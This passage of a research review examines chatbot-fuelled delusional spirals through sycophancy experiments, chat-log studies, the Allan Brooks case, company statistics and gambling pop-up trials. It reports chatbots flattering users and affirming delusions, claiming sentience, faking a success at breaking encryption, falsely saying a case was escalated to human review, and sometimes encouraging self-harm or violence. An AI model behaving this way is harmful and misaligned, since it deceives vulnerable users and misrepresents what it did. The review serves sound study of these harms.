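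When asked, the weaker models rated the user's distress about equally in both versions, so they did not fail because they missed it. But in the final phase, OLMo-3-7B pointed the user towards help in 37% of replies to users without a delusion and 8% of replies to users with one. The longer a model had gone along with the user's premise, the less likely it was to intervene.

The researchers then had the four open models take an extra step before each reply.

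- Assessing the user's distress multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36 in conversations without a delusion. With a delusion, the figure was about 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69), so the benefit disappeared.
- Checking for a delusion and then writing a recommendation on how to respond was the only step that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions. It did not bring offers of help back to the level in the other conversations.
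- A fixed safety instruction made offers of help more likely, but its effect on confirmation could have been chance.
- Summarising the conversation made offers of help less likely and seemed to increase confirmation, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. This could be a problem for products that carry summaries from one conversation to the next.

The step that worked best relied on a poor detector. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the non-delusional ones. A company could use a stronger model as the detector, but Aquilina and colleagues did not test this. Their simulated users also reacted to each reply, so part of any benefit may have come from the conversation becoming calmer.

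*AI Psychosis* (2026) tested a related approach, in which the model adjusted its replies according to a running score for delusional language in the user's messages. This substantially slowed the growth of delusional language. Both studies support adapting replies to the user's current state over relying on one standing instruction.

### Corrections partway through a conversation

A reality-check prompt usually comes after the chatbot has already affirmed the belief. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested corrections at that point, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5 and with simulated users. In one version, the model was instructed at the fourth turn to be honest. In another, it was told that its engagement had made the user more confident, and in a third it was asked to assess its own conduct. Each correction produced explicit pushback, but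 the model affirmed the belief again within a few turns, once the user returned to the original subject.

The same model criticised the claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge. Luthra suggests, but did not test, that the model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. That fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones more than the user's messages do. The experiments were small, but they suggest that a company should repeat a correction or remove the earlier replies from the model's context.

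In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic grounding messages, a safety persona set once at the start, and no intervention. They removed the intervention text before scoring so that it could not sway the judges. Each group had nine conversations of 12 turns, which is too few to rank the three reliably.

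Users sometimes ask the chatbot for a reality check themselves. After 116 turns, Lee, a fictional user, asked whether he was unwell, and GPT-4o told him that "the glitches are real". When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked for an evaluation, GPT-4o defended its replies. Gemini acknowledged that it had reinforced the delusions, so it could evidently identify the problem when asked to evaluate the conversation as a test.

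These results favour giving the check to a separate model that has taken no part in the conversation but can read the transcript. GPT-5.2 was more lenient when it saw only Lee's latest message, because a strange sentence on its own could be a metaphor or the start of a novel. No human user in these studies saw a reality-check prompt. The corrections went to the models, and the simulated users kept following their instructions.

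### Agreement and good evidence

A model that agrees less with users may also respond less to evidence they give it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested this in two-turn conversations. The model answered a question, then received feedback that contained either pressure alone or evidence that the answer was wrong. Interventions that made models resist pressure often also made them ignore evidence. Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network, which helps explain why they are hard to separate.

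*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that sycophancy and useful updating rose and fell together across models and mitigation methods, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download). The paper recommends measuring both whenever someone claims to have reduced sycophancy.

Some frightening claims are true, and a chatbot that treats every report of stalking as paranoia will fail people who are being stalked. Training a model to hold its position could also protect a delusion from contrary evidence. When nobody came to meet Micky Small at the beach, that was evidence against what ChatGPT had told her, but a model trained this way might have defended the story more firmly. Tests of delusional conversations should therefore include users who are right and users who bring evidence against something the chatbot has said.

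### Harm that no single reply reveals

Morrin argues that most safety tests check for harmful replies when they should assess the whole conversation. People can deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, for instance by losing sleep, withdrawing from others or using the chatbot compulsively. A chatbot's careful replies could all get perfect scores even if the user is writing to it at four in the morning, ten nights in a row. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly argues that the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, read together, can show a person becoming psychotic even when each reply looks benign.

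Kirgis and colleagues scored every turn, which answers part of this criticism because it shows when a safeguard appears and whether it lasts. But it can't show the user's state of mind, since someone who is agitated and certain can type almost the same words as someone who is calm and open to doubt. Morrin wants researchers to ask people how certain they are after a conversation, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how they slept that night.

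Those answers could change which replies count as good. Many tests reward a refusal, but Morrin points out that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes, and an abrupt refusal might affect a distressed user similarly. Even the best replies in the study by Nicholls and colleagues carry some of this risk. GPT-5.2 wrote long, formal answers full of lists and recast the shared story as metaphor, which the researchers think a user could experience as withdrawal or even gaslighting. When Lee wanted a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted one asking them for help. The raters could score that letter for safety, but they could not find out whether a real person in Lee's position would have sent it.

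## Chat logs, interviews and company figures

The replays in DelusionEval can't show what a user would have done after a different reply. The original logs, interviews with users and figures that companies publish come closer to showing this. None of this evidence is experimental, but some of it covers weeks or months, which the experiments don't.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, coded 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that runs a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how often heavy use leads to delusions. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of mutual influence to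 the same logs.

The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each behaviour fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. Most behaviours counted as present at 7 or above, and those involving self-harm or violence at 9 or above.

To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61 among the humans and 0.57 between the model and the human majority. These values are moderate to good for such subjective judgements, but the model mostly over-detected the behaviour. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, the model found it in 49 of 280 messages, while the human majority found it in 25. Percentages based on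 the model's labels may therefore be too high.

In the average log, more than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic by this coding. These include messages that only summarised what the user had said, which a good listener also does. A clearer sign of sycophancy is that 37.5% of all chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. This pooled figure depends heavily on two people, whose logs contain almost half of all the messages.

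All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot claimed feelings or sentience in at least 18 of the logs. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances suggesting it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

### Messages that preceded longer conversations

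Moore and colleagues also used the presence of a behaviour in a message to predict how many messages were still to come, allowing for how far into the conversation the message appeared. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, misrepresented its abilities or attributed grand significance to the user.

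The researchers write in their conclusion that such themes "promoted" very long conversations, but the data can't establish that. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably both write romantic messages and keep talking, whatever the chatbot replies. In the abstract, the researchers are more careful and say the themes could also result from heavy use. The result for misrepresented abilities is even weaker, because the model's labels for that behaviour agreed with the human majority barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08).

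In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots do neither. Nobody has tested whether following this advice would shorten a spiral.

The logs also show that some users designed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several new conversations, refining it along the way. For a user like this, starting a new chat after a session break would not remove the old context, even if the company had switched off the chatbot's memory.

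### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read all 81 messages that the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. They did not search the unflagged messages in the same way, so the count may miss people who wrote in euphemisms.

In response to the 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The original replies in DelusionEval did worse, probably because of how that test selected its conversations. In response to 82 messages about harming others, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a mix-up with the figure for discouragement.

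Many of the users had repeated crises while talking to the chatbot. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that giving people a crisis line number may not be effective for everyone. They suggest that crisis responders could instead review flagged chats and join the conversation.

The repeated crises show that the safeguards of the time failed to protect these users. They are much weaker evidence about how well a referral nudge works when it appears reliably, because over two-fifths of the suicidal messages received neither discouragement nor a referral. The study had no comparison group, and a user whose crisis passed after one referral would be less likely to seek out a study of people harmed by chatbots. The logs alone also can't show whether anyone who was given a phone number called it.

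### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He gave his entire ChatGPT history to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Over 21 days in May 2025, he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply.

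Brooks began the conversation by asking ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, after his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about it. When Brooks questioned how scientists model the world, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful", and its tone turned from informative to flattering. It then called his vague idea about time and numbers revolutionary. At midnight, eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he said that he had not finished high school, it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world.

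Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Someone who trusted the chatbot would take each reassurance as further evidence, so the checks may well have strengthened the belief they were meant to test. Throughout the three weeks, small print at the bottom of the conversation warned that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". His belief kept escalating despite the warning, though one case can't prove that such a label never helps.

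When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT said it had used his mathematics to break industry-standard encryption, but its programs had made little progress and it had faked the success. Brooks believed he had to prevent a disaster and wrote to security professionals and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and later that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

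Brooks's friends did little to check his beliefs either. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, replied to a screenshot with "You might be onto something!" and was drawn into the story along with others. Konigsberg's model of a listener who takes the user at her word predicts a small shift of this kind. A message telling Brooks to talk to a friend could have led him to Louis.

The silence from experts eventually made Brooks doubt again. ChatGPT insisted that the work was sound, so he described it to Google's Gemini, the chatbot he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that the work was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and added that language models can produce convincing but false narratives. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that the work was not sound. It suggested professional help and gave him a suicide hotline only after that, once he had written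 that his mental health was far worse.

Gemini's reply contradicted Brooks's belief and offered another explanation for everything ChatGPT had told him. In the Bayesian arithmetic, that explanation is like a sycophancy warning that a user applies to all earlier messages. Brooks already had doubts and had waited weeks for answers, so the case can't show whether the same reply would have worked on the third day.

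The Times gave excerpts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, fewer than 20 messages each, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had each model write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they joined. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The Times concluded that Gemini had earlier recognised the delusion because Brooks presented the whole scenario in his first message. Luthra likewise found that a model can criticise claims presented on their own and still affirm them within a conversation.

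Clinicians disagreed about what had happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Steven Adler's proposals

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole transcript and examined what happened after the spiral ended. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that Brooks told ChatGPT that someone had to report its behaviour to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that the case was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do either. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler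 had worked at the company for four years but still found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. Its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and manage what it remembered. After he objected, the team sent him general advice about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

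Adler makes four main proposals.

- Chatbots should describe their own abilities truthfully. Companies could give the model an up-to-date list of its features and test its answers regularly.
- Companies should staff support teams so that serious reports reach someone who can act on them.
- Companies should use the safety tools they already have. Adler ran classifiers, programs that sort messages automatically, which OpenAI had developed with MIT and published. According to Futurism, they marked over 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and over 90% as affirming that he was unique.
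- Chatbots should gently nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones.

The classifier results show that OpenAI could have detected the flattery while it was happening. The classifiers' usefulness as a warning depends on how often they also flag harmless chats, which could be often if a model flatters everyone.

The proposal to start new chats has the most support from other evidence, including Gemini's reply to Brooks. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed part of the transcript for the Times, pointed out that a new ChatGPT conversation still draws on the old ones when memory is on.

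### What ended the spirals

Press accounts describe how several spirals ended. The four people below all belong to the Human Line's support group.

| Person | Belief | What came just before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | He had invented mathematics that could break encryption | Silence from experts, then Gemini's opinion |
| Micky Small | She was about to meet her soulmate | A second meeting at which nobody appeared |
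| Chad Nicholls | He and ChatGPT were teaching language models empathy | A television report about Brooks |
| James | ChatGPT was alive and he had to free it | A newspaper article about Brooks |

Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, spent six months on his project, at times talking to ChatGPT from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. His therapy chatbot kept failing its tests, and he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of this was real. He told CBS News that it answered, "Oh yeah, absolutely." The television segment struck him because ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both him and Brooks.

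James, who uses only his middle name in interviews, had spent $900 on a computer to rescue the chatbot from OpenAI. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he recognised his own experience within a few paragraphs of the article about Brooks.

Nicholls and James each learned from the reports that ChatGPT had told someone else a similar story, though neither report addressed their beliefs directly. Praise that a chatbot gives to many people is nearly as likely to appear when a discovery is worthless as when it is real, so by Bayes' rule it provides almost no support for the discovery. Learning that others received similar praise therefore weakens the evidence from months of past messages at once. A company could include this information in a reality-check prompt, for instance by showing a user how similar other people's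 "discoveries" were, but no trial has tested this.

Brooks's story doesn't persuade everyone. He told Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, that for every email he gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from someone who insists that their own discovery is real. The people who write to him are not a random sample, but his remark is rare evidence about those the story did not persuade, because the accounts that reach newspapers come almost entirely from people who got out of their delusions.

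The last event before a spiral ends is not necessarily what ended it. Small kept believing for a month after her first failed meeting, at the beach, though it was the same sort of evidence as her second, at the bookstore. Brooks had already met with weeks of silence when he turned to Gemini. Doubts may have built up until almost any further evidence would have been enough, and nobody knows how many spirals fade without any particular event.

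Most of the relatives in these accounts are people the user stopped listening to. One of the support group's co-founders, known as Dex, lost his marriage after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He is still looking for something that could change her mind. Nicholls withdrew from his family during his project. None of the four people in the table credits a relative with ending the spiral, although families may have helped in cases that reporters never heard about.

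The support group's moderators say it has had some success. New members write an introduction, read those of others, and often notice how alike the stories are. Some people relapse and come back within days. The moderators do best with people who have already begun to doubt, and they now screen applicants by video call because some earlier arrivals argued that their delusions were true. For both reasons, the group's results look better than they would among everyone in a spiral.

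They also find scientific delusions easier to break than spiritual ones, because some scientific claims can be proved wrong. Small's belief was spiritual, but it included a prediction about a time and a place. Brooks said some people are now so deep in a delusion that they see it in everything and no longer need ChatGPT, and a session break could not help them.

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on grand theories. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Participants described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

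The project's team had interviewed 15 people by April 2026. Its poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), lists the rejection of concerns from family and others among the things that insulated participants from reality. The poster has a heading for "the break" but gives no counts of what caused it. One participant had asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, and another had no plans to stop using chatbots because they were so productive.

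These interviews do not independently confirm the log study. Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community of people with such experiences, and Moore and colleagues note that many of their participants also gave interviews for the project. The logs, interviews and press accounts therefore draw largely on the same small group of people.

No one in the table credits a disclaimer, a break pop-up or a crisis line. This is weak evidence against the pop-up, because Brooks's spiral ended before OpenAI introduced it in August 2025, and Small's probably did too. Nicholls's probably continued into the autumn, but the reports don't mention whether he saw the pop-up. Asking ChatGPT for a reality check failed repeatedly for all three. They were using it in 2025, and the replay tests suggest that some newer models would have answered differently.

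### What companies have published about users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would include about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, with some overlap.

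These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many users would have had psychosis or suicidal thoughts anyway, and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots. The first figure also doesn't show how many people had delusional spirals. OpenAI's definitions include isolated delusions, but its estimate is for emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Someone happily awaiting a soulmate might not be counted, and the two clinicians' views of Brooks suggest that experts could disagree about whether he should be.

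Rare conditions are also hard to count automatically. Suppose that 700 users in a million (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. The measured rate would then be 0.16%, more than twice the true figure, and most of the people flagged would show no such signs. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote but does not give its detector's error rates. Moore and colleagues found a similar problem when they checked their own model's strictest labels by hand. Only 82 of the 133 messages flagged as violent really were.

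Outsiders can't settle the matter without the data, and NPR said in the Michigan Public story that it could not verify the 0.07% figure. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, so a later rise or fall might reflect a new definition rather than a change in users.

### What companies have published about replies

The rest of OpenAI's figures describe how the model replied after an update to GPT-5 in October 2025. Each column uses a different method.

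| Topic | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Fall compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Replies passing an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Replies improved by every method of measurement, but the size of the improvement varied. On psychosis and mania, the automated test implies that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. Part of the reason is that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. heise online's *ChatGPT* questioned this change of baseline.

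The graders also differ. According to OpenAI's technical account of the update, language models grade the automated tests against the company's own policies. OpenAI also used its definitions of good and bad replies to train the model, so a high score partly shows that the training worked as intended. The clinicians are a more independent check, although they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies.

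The automated scores are also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. In documentation for the later GPT-5.1, OpenAI says such tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. This method resembles the replays in DelusionEval and is a sensible way to look for failures.

All of these figures, including those from live traffic, measure only the chatbot's replies. A 65% fall in undesired replies could mean that many fewer people became deluded, or that people who were already certain argued with ChatGPT or went to another chatbot. OpenAI has the records to check whether users with signs of psychosis later stopped showing them, but the October post doesn't report this. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that companies are more inclined to publish analyses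 that reflect well on them.

Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek emotional support, advice or companionship. Most of these conversations may be harmless. The estimate is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages of users. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour, told the Times in 2025 that Anthropic was trying to make Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern at grandiose thoughts or shifts in mood.

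In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI promised a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. OpenAI also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimate of how many users were in difficulty. By August 2026, it had included mental health tests with simulated users in its safety report on an update to GPT-5.6.

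## Gambling pop-ups and enforced breaks

Gambling is the closest older parallel to a delusional spiral, and researchers have published trials of messages that interrupt play since at least 2006. People who play slot machines or online casino games for hours can slip into dissociation, an absorbed state in which they lose track of time and money. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) describes a theory that this state is rewarding in itself because it offers an escape from distress. Many gamblers also hold false beliefs that keep them playing, such as the illusion of control, the belief that their choices can influence a random outcome. Regulators have responded partly by requiring breaks in play, which in New Zealand must occur at least every 30 minutes on gambling machines. By comparison, New York allows companion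 chatbots to go three hours between notices.

Most of the messages belong to one of four types.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | States a fact about gambling or its risks | "All gambling games are part chance" |
| Self-appraisal | Asks players to examine their own behaviour | "Have you spent more money than you intended?" |
| Personalised feedback | Reports the player's own time, bets or losses, sometimes next to other people's | "You have now played 1,000 slot games" |
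| Limit reminder | Tells players that they are near or at a limit they set before starting | "You have reached your preset limit" |

A gambling "reality check" is feedback of the third type, so it doesn't mention what players believe.

### Laboratories and simulated websites

Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, pooled 18 papers on pop-ups that appeared during play. The average effect size was 0.41 for what they call cognition (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.7) and 0.51 for behaviour, such as the amount bet or number of games played (roughly 0.3 to 0.7).

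The first figure is a poor guide to how strongly players hold false beliefs, since a player can remember a message and still expect to beat the machine. The figure combines false beliefs with very different outcomes, including whether people remembered the message, how absorbed they felt and how well they could estimate their spending.

Fourteen of the 18 papers reported only laboratory work. Just two included a follow-up, one after a week and the other after two, so the meta-analysis can't show whether the effects last. The papers also included too few problem gamblers to tell whether pop-ups help them.

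The results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. The largest effects came from personal messages, such as a reminder that players had reached their own limit. Messages with no effect tended to be generic. One of them, "No matter how you play, you cannot influence the outcome of the game", directly contradicts the illusion of control, but the comparison group saw a pop-up with the word "Pause", so the study tested only what the sentence added to an interruption.

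Bjørseth and colleagues found no difference between laboratory and real-world results, but only four of the behavioural effects came from real-world studies. An effect size can also make a change in a rare outcome look large. In one of the real-world studies, an online casino began telling players when they had played 1,000 slot games. Of the 4,205 sessions that reached this point, 45 ended there, compared with 5 of 4,220 before the casino introduced the message. A standard conversion turns this ninefold increase into an effect size of about 1.2, although 99% of the sessions continued. A later version compared players with others and suggested a break. After this version, 1.4% of sessions ended, compared with 0.7% after a simple message.

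*Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021) reports a more realistic laboratory experiment. French online gamblers played on their favourite website at a hospital in Nantes, using their own accounts and money, for up to three hours. Four pop-ups interrupted each session. The researchers randomly assigned people to informative messages ("Gambling involves risks: debt, loneliness, and addiction"), self-appraisal messages ("Do you need to think about taking a break?") or blank ones. The analysis covers 58 people who played poker or bet on sports and horses. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded anyone with a severe gambling problem.

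At the end of the session, neither informative nor blank messages had reliably changed how long people played, how much they bet or what they believed. Fifteen days later, one belief, the illusion of control, had shifted among gamblers at moderate risk of problems. It had fallen by 1.9 points on average after informative messages and risen by 2.7 after blank ones.

This is the trial's only evidence that a pop-up can weaken a false belief, and it is weak. Only 16 people saw the informative messages, and not all of them were at risk. Illusion of control was one of ten outcomes the researchers compared at that point, and more than half of the gap came from the rise in the blank group. Sports and horse bettors who saw self-appraisal messages gambled for less time over the following days than those who saw blank ones, but they also expected more from gambling.

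The informative messages shifted the belief, but people remembered the self-appraisal questions better. Of those who saw the questions, 77% could recall one correctly, compared with 35% for the informative messages. Of the people who saw either type, 83% said that it had little or no effect on their play. More than half of the participants, and 69% of those at risk, found the pop-ups disturbing, and some associated them with advertising. Since 90% of participants considered their time and spending appropriate, many may have thought that the warnings applied to someone else. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested the same explanation for the failure of their sycophancy warnings.

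The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, ran a much larger experiment in August 2025, reported in *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed a simulated gambling website to 4,532 UK adults who gamble and let them bet imaginary money on it. Some participants saw one of three messages at the top of the page, and the others saw none. Afterwards, the researchers asked how likely they were to take each of six protective steps in the next three months, such as setting a spending limit. On average, 21.1% of those who saw no message said they were likely to take a given step, compared with 24.5% of those who saw a message that presented such steps as normal for everyone. Adding a question to encourage reflection made no significant further difference to intentions.

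These results measure intentions, which the researchers treat as an upper limit on what people would actually do. None of the messages significantly changed intentions among the 1,849 participants already at some risk of harm. About 8% of people who saw no message left the site without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one. But participants had come to answer a survey, so they lost nothing by skipping the game. Among those who chose a game, the messages did not significantly change how much they staked.

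### Field experiments on gambling sites

Results from real gamblers are less encouraging. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) describes two field experiments with 14,153 customers of two online companies. One covered casino games for about eight weeks, and the other covered betting for about six. The table shows how much more or less each group bet than customers who saw no message. "Heavy players" are the quarter of customers who had bet the most beforehand.

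| Message | Casino, all players | Casino, heavy players | Betting, all players | Betting, heavy players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality check after each hour of play | +4.5% | −9.7% | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Tips on healthy gambling | +0.3% | −0.8% | +5.5% | +8.3% |
| Warning about high and rising activity | +8.9% | −3.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fortnightly statement of wins and losses | Not tested | Not tested | +4.6% | −11.4% |

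None of the messages significantly reduced betting. The authority's summary reports no significant effect in either direction, but the 8.9% increase after the high-activity warning is statistically significant. This probably doesn't show that the warning backfired. With six comparisons among all players, chance would produce at least one result this unlikely about one time in nine. Also, only customers who already played a lot and had recently increased their play saw the warning, and the estimate for heavy players is a small decrease.

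The experiments can't rule out a benefit for heavy players. Each group of heavy players had about 180 to 700 people, too few to distinguish even a 10% reduction from chance.

Both companies had used the hourly reality check before the experiments, so customers in the group that saw no message had their usual one removed. Their betting did not increase, possibly because players were already closing the pop-up without reading it. The authority made all the messages easy to dismiss because it wanted to test the effect of information rather than irritation, but it could not check whether players noticed them.

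*Inviting Online Gamblers To Do A Self-test* (Jonsson, Lakew and Lindner, 2025) studied 12,000 customers of Svenska Spel, a state-owned Swedish gambling company. After logging in, 8,000 of them saw an invitation to take a questionnaire about their gambling, with either 5 or 15 questions. The other 4,000 saw no invitation. About 6% of those invited started the test, and most of them finished it. Over the next four weeks, the invited customers did not gamble significantly less than the others or make more use of tools such as deposit limits.

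The trial tested the effect of being invited to take the questionnaire more than the effect of completing it. If everyone who completed it had then gambled a fifth less, the average for all invited customers would have fallen by only about 1%, which the trial could not have detected. The answers were also implausibly reassuring. The results showed no problem for 85% of those who finished, and heavy gamblers reported no more problems than lighter ones. Jonsson and colleagues suspect that people understated their difficulties.

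They also examined records from another Swedish company, ATG, without randomising anyone. After completing a self-test there, 1% of people lowered a gambling limit and 1.8% raised one.

### How long a break has to be

Some gambling companies lock players out for a while instead of only advising them to stop. Supporters argue that a pause ends dissociation and lets people think. Critics argue that interrupting a habit creates an unpleasant tension, which people then try to relieve by finishing what they started.

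Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015), in *Breaks in Play*, tested breaks that came without a message. In the study, 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then had no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Craving was higher after the three-minute break than after no break, and highest after the eight-minute break. The breaks made no difference to dissociation. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, repeat an earlier objection that the students were unlikely to have become dissociated after 15 minutes of play with no real money at stake.

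What people do during a break may affect how much it slows their betting. In the laboratory study *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, Parke, Dickinson and colleagues compared a passive three-minute break with three minutes of a task that required people to hold back their responses. Both slowed betting during a losing run, and the task appeared to slow it more, but neither made people stop sooner.

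The best evidence on break length is from Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian government's gambling company, which already locked online players out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. In April and May 2020, Hopfgartner and colleagues randomly assigned its customers to breaks of different lengths. The study covered 21,129 players and almost 157,000 breaks. The table shows how long players stayed away after their breaks ended.

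| Enforced break | Half were playing again within | A quarter stayed away for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

The shorter breaks therefore kept players away for very little longer than the lockout itself. In some groups, the message also showed players how much they had bet, won and lost that day, but this did not significantly change how long they stayed away.

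In the hour after a break of any length, players typically bet about a fifth less than in the hour before it. This was probably a return to normal after an unusually heavy session, since longer breaks did not lead to a larger drop. Players in the trial were not asked about craving, but if longer breaks had increased it, they should have come back sooner or bet more. They did neither, which is some reassurance that the craving result does not translate into heavier gambling.

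*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) examined the same experiment after everyone returned to 90-second breaks. Most of the effect disappeared, but players who had been through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited 60% to 66% longer before playing again. That is less than one extra minute for the typical player, who had originally waited less than two minutes. About 97% of players in every group were still active after the experiment, so the longer breaks did not drive customers away.

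An hour-long break may do more, but the evidence is weaker. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, studied British customers of an online casino operator that began locking players out for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. Among players who reached a tenth deposit, the share who placed no further bets that day rose from 0.1% in the four weeks before the change to 45% in the four weeks after.

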